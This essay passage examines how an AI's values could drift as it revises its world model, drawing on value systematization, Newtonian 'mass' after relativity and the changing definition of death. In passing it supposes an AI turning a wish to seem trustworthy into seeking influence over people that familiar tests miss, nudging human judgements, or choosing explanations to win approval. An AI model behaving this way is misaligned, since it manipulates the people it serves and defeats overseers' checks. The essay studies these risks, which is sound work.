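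Other commenters pointed out a weakness in the cake analogy. Nothing else the child values depends on the cake, whereas for many believers God is what makes other things good. One commenter added that a committed believer wouldn't accept a future unbelieving self as a legitimate heir, even if the unbeliever later insisted that nothing important had changed. The earlier and later selves would therefore judge the same revision differently.

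In *Value systematization*, Ngo describes a more active kind of change, in which an agent learns to represent its values as special cases of simpler and broader ones, much as physicists came to treat Newton's mechanics as a special case of general relativity. Ngo's clearest example is utilitarianism, which replaces many moral intuitions with the single aim of maximising welfare. Systematization involves a tradeoff between simplicity and conservatism, which here means preserving existing values.

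In the medical example, a single threshold on the combined score is simpler than separate limits on pain and mobility, but it changes the classification of a few patients. An agent that cares a lot about simplicity may accept those changes, while a conservative one may not.

Systematization can be harmless or even helpful. Ngo suggests that an AI might combine obedience and human morality into the goal of doing what people would have wanted in some idealised setting. But an AI that values emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy, might systematize these values into the goal of gaining influence over people. The old values would still look like special cases of the new one, so a test on familiar situations could miss the change.

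### When the human model moves

People revise their models too, and will learn some new concepts from the AI. A chain that ends in M_0 then ends in a model nobody uses any more. The chain could end in the current human model instead, but the AI may have influenced that model.

The pain threshold for patients with good mobility again starts at 3, but this time the AI fits a new map to current human judgements at each revision, and its threshold comes out 0.2 too high each time. People see the AI's classifications every day, and by the next revision their own threshold has moved halfway towards the AI's. After ten revisions, the human threshold is 4.0 and the AI's is 4.1. Every fit was accurate to within 0.2, and the gap between people and the AI never grew, yet both thresholds have moved by about 1 point. People can detect the change only by comparing their current judgements with a record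 of the original ones, and they can't tell from that comparison whether they learned something about pain or just got used to the AI.

### Telling drift from correction

A criterion that separates drift from legitimate correction should at least get easy cases right. Until the 1980s, doctors often operated on newborns with little or no anaesthesia, partly because they believed newborns hardly felt pain. Evidence of strong stress responses during surgery helped change this practice. A hospital's M_0 might contain the old belief, while its stated value is that no patient should be in pain. One proposed revision counts newborns' pain. Another replaces pain with the score patients write on a form, although some write a low number to go home sooner. Most people would call the first revision a correction and the second drift.

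| Criterion for a legitimate change | Counting newborns' pain | Using reported scores |
|---|---|---|
| It agrees with the old model's verdicts | Rejected | Accepted, as long as patients are honest |
| It makes values simpler and more coherent | Accepted | Accepted |
| People endorse it afterwards | Accepted | Probably accepted |
| It follows from correcting a false belief | Accepted | Rejected |
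| People would have endorsed it beforehand if they had known the facts | Accepted | Rejected |
| People reach it in whatever order they learn the facts | Accepted | Rejected |

Checking for agreement with old verdicts gives the wrong answer in both cases, because the old model's verdict on newborns is the mistake. We can't use coherence to tell the two changes apart. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, describes how people who adopt an institution's metrics as their own values end up with values that are clear, coherent and shared, but also narrower, since institutions need measures that are stable and easy to record. Later endorsement is a similarly weak test, because staff who have worked with the form for years may no longer see what it leaves out.

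The last three criteria handle the hospital case correctly but have difficulty with other cases. Some apparent moral progress doesn't correct any factual belief. A person who already knows everything about how animals suffer can decide that it matters, changing only a value. The arguments that Dale and Saad study are also difficult, because they attack the justification of a value without showing that any particular factual belief is false.

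Whether people endorse a change beforehand depends on who explains the facts and how. An AI could choose the explanation most likely to win their approval, so this criterion is only as trustworthy as the explanation. The believer who can't accept an unbelieving heir would still reject the change, however well informed.

Requiring the same result in every order is too strict. *Science-informed normativity* (2022) describes two people with very similar values who both want to avoid coercion. Both come to see the mind as a collection of parts, some of which pressure others, for instance through guilt. One decides that only coercion of other people matters, while the other decides to stop coercing parts of the self as well. Both decisions seem reasonable, but if they differ because of a small difference in what each person heard first, this requirement would rule out both.

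An AI could still combine the two criteria about false beliefs and prior endorsement. If a revision corrects a factual error and the people affected would clearly have wanted the correction, the AI could update the translation and keep a record. It would refer any other change to humans before acting on it. They would then decide the hard cases, as they have decided similar ones before.

### "Mass" after relativity

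In Newton's physics, the mass of an object is the same for every observer, and momentum equals mass times velocity. Special relativity has two quantities that each keep one of these properties. Proper mass is the same for every observer, but multiplying it by velocity doesn't give the momentum. Relativistic mass times velocity does give the momentum, but relativistic mass depends on how fast the object moves relative to the observer.

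The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973) that there is no fact about which of these Newton's word "mass" referred to. He proposed that it partially denoted both. An old statement counts as true if it is true on both readings, false if false on both, and neither if the readings disagree. "A body with more mass needs more force for the same acceleration between two speeds" is true on both. "Momentum is mass times velocity" is true on only one reading, so it is neither true nor false.

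Suppose someone stated a value in Newton's terms, such as a preference for spacecraft with less mass. One craft has a proper mass of 10 tonnes and moves at 80% of the speed of light. Another has a proper mass of 12 tonnes and is at rest. Their relativistic masses are 16.7 and 12 tonnes, so the first craft is preferable if "mass" is translated as proper mass, and the second if it is translated as relativistic mass. At the speed at which the Earth orbits the Sun, the two translations differ by only 5 parts in a billion, so nobody could have detected the ambiguity in the situations Newton's concept was made for.

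Field's rule suggests a cautious policy in which an AI acts on a translated value when all acceptable translations agree and asks people when they don't. The policy needs a list of acceptable translations, and philosophers dispute that list even for Newton's "mass". John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in *Against Indeterminacy* (1977) that Newton's word referred to proper mass, which plays the same role in both theories when they are written in a suitable four-dimensional form. Most physicists today also use "mass" for proper mass. This later convention shows that people can agree on a successor without settling what the old word meant, though it doesn't show that Earman and Fine were right about Newton.

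### The definition of death since 1968

The choice between two kinds of mass affects few people's plans, but a definition of death affects treatment, organ donation and inheritance. For most of history, doctors declared death when heartbeat and breathing had stopped for good. The brain stopped working within minutes of the heart, so nobody had to decide which organ mattered. Mechanical ventilators then let a heart keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working.

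| Criterion | What its supporters wanted to preserve | Brain has stopped, ventilator keeps heart going | Permanently unconscious, breathes unaided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and breathing stop (before 1968) | The familiar signs that life has ended | Alive | Alive |
| The brain permanently stops working (Harvard committee, 1968) | Limits on hopeless treatment, and a clear rule for taking organs | Dead | Alive |
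| Circulation and breathing stop, or the whole brain does (US model law, 1981) | Death as the end of the organism as a whole | Dead | Alive |
| Loss of the capacity for consciousness and of the capacity to breathe (Britain, developed from 1976) | The two capacities considered essential to human life | Dead | Alive |
| Permanent loss of consciousness (philosophers' proposals since the 1970s) | The person, as distinct from the body | Dead | Dead |

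All these criteria agree about a patient whose heart, lungs and brain have permanently stopped. In a chain of abstractions, each criterion would be a different map, and all of the maps would pass every test from the period before ventilators.

The Harvard committee's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* (1968) gave two practical reasons for a new criterion for death. Comatose patients were a burden to their families and to hospitals, and the old criteria caused controversy over transplants. The committee said little about why a permanently inactive brain amounted to death. A US presidential commission argued in *Defining Death* (1981) that the brain integrates the parts of the body into one organism, so an organism without a working brain no longer exists as a whole. On this account, the new criterion measures the same thing as the old one.

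Later evidence counted against the factual part of this reason. In 1998 the neurologist Alan Shewmon collected about 175 cases of bodies surviving at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death, in one case for more than 14 years. Such bodies can heal wounds and fight infections, and some have sustained pregnancies. Another presidential council accepted in 2008 that the body doesn't need the brain for this kind of integration. Most of its members kept the criterion anyway and gave a new reason, that a living organism must act on its surroundings to meet its own needs, as it does when it breathes.

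The false-belief criterion fits this case poorly. The 1968 change responded more to a new machine than to a mistake about bodies. The reason given in 1981 did rest on a belief that later evidence undermined, but the definition stayed the same. A critic can call this drift and say that a practical need for organs came first and the reasons followed. A defender can reply that people had always cared about something more than a beating heart, and needed several attempts to say what it was. Although careful authors argued publicly for each step, the record still doesn't show which description is right.

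The law has not resolved this disagreement. The model law of 1981 requires all functions of the entire brain to have ended, but the standard tests don't check whether the brain still regulates hormones, and in some patients who meet the tests' criteria for death, it does. The US body responsible for the model law began revising it but paused in 2023 without agreement. New Jersey lets people reject brain death on religious grounds, so a girl named Jahi McMath was legally dead in California from 2013 but legally alive in New Jersey until 2018. An AI could similarly keep different translations for different people, but only for decisions that affect nobody else.

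### How far the analogies reach

These histories show that a revision can leave a concept with several reasonable successors that agree on every familiar case. They don't show how often this happens, because philosophers write about the concepts that didn't carry over cleanly. "Water", for example, carried over with much less trouble when chemists discovered its composition.

Neither history contains a formal chain. Nobody wrote down a complete causal model in which death was a variable, so there is no map to compose or abstraction error to calculate. The meaning of "mass" also changed in a single revision, so it can't show how errors build up over many revisions.

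The people who proposed the new definitions of death were also in a different position from an AI revising its model. They understood the old definition from using it, shared most of its purposes and had to persuade others who could refuse. An AI may lack that understanding, and it may benefit from a translation that makes its task easier. People would also have less time to debate each revision. Americans have debated brain death for more than fifty years, and an AI that revised its model weekly would make about 2,600 revisions in fifty years.
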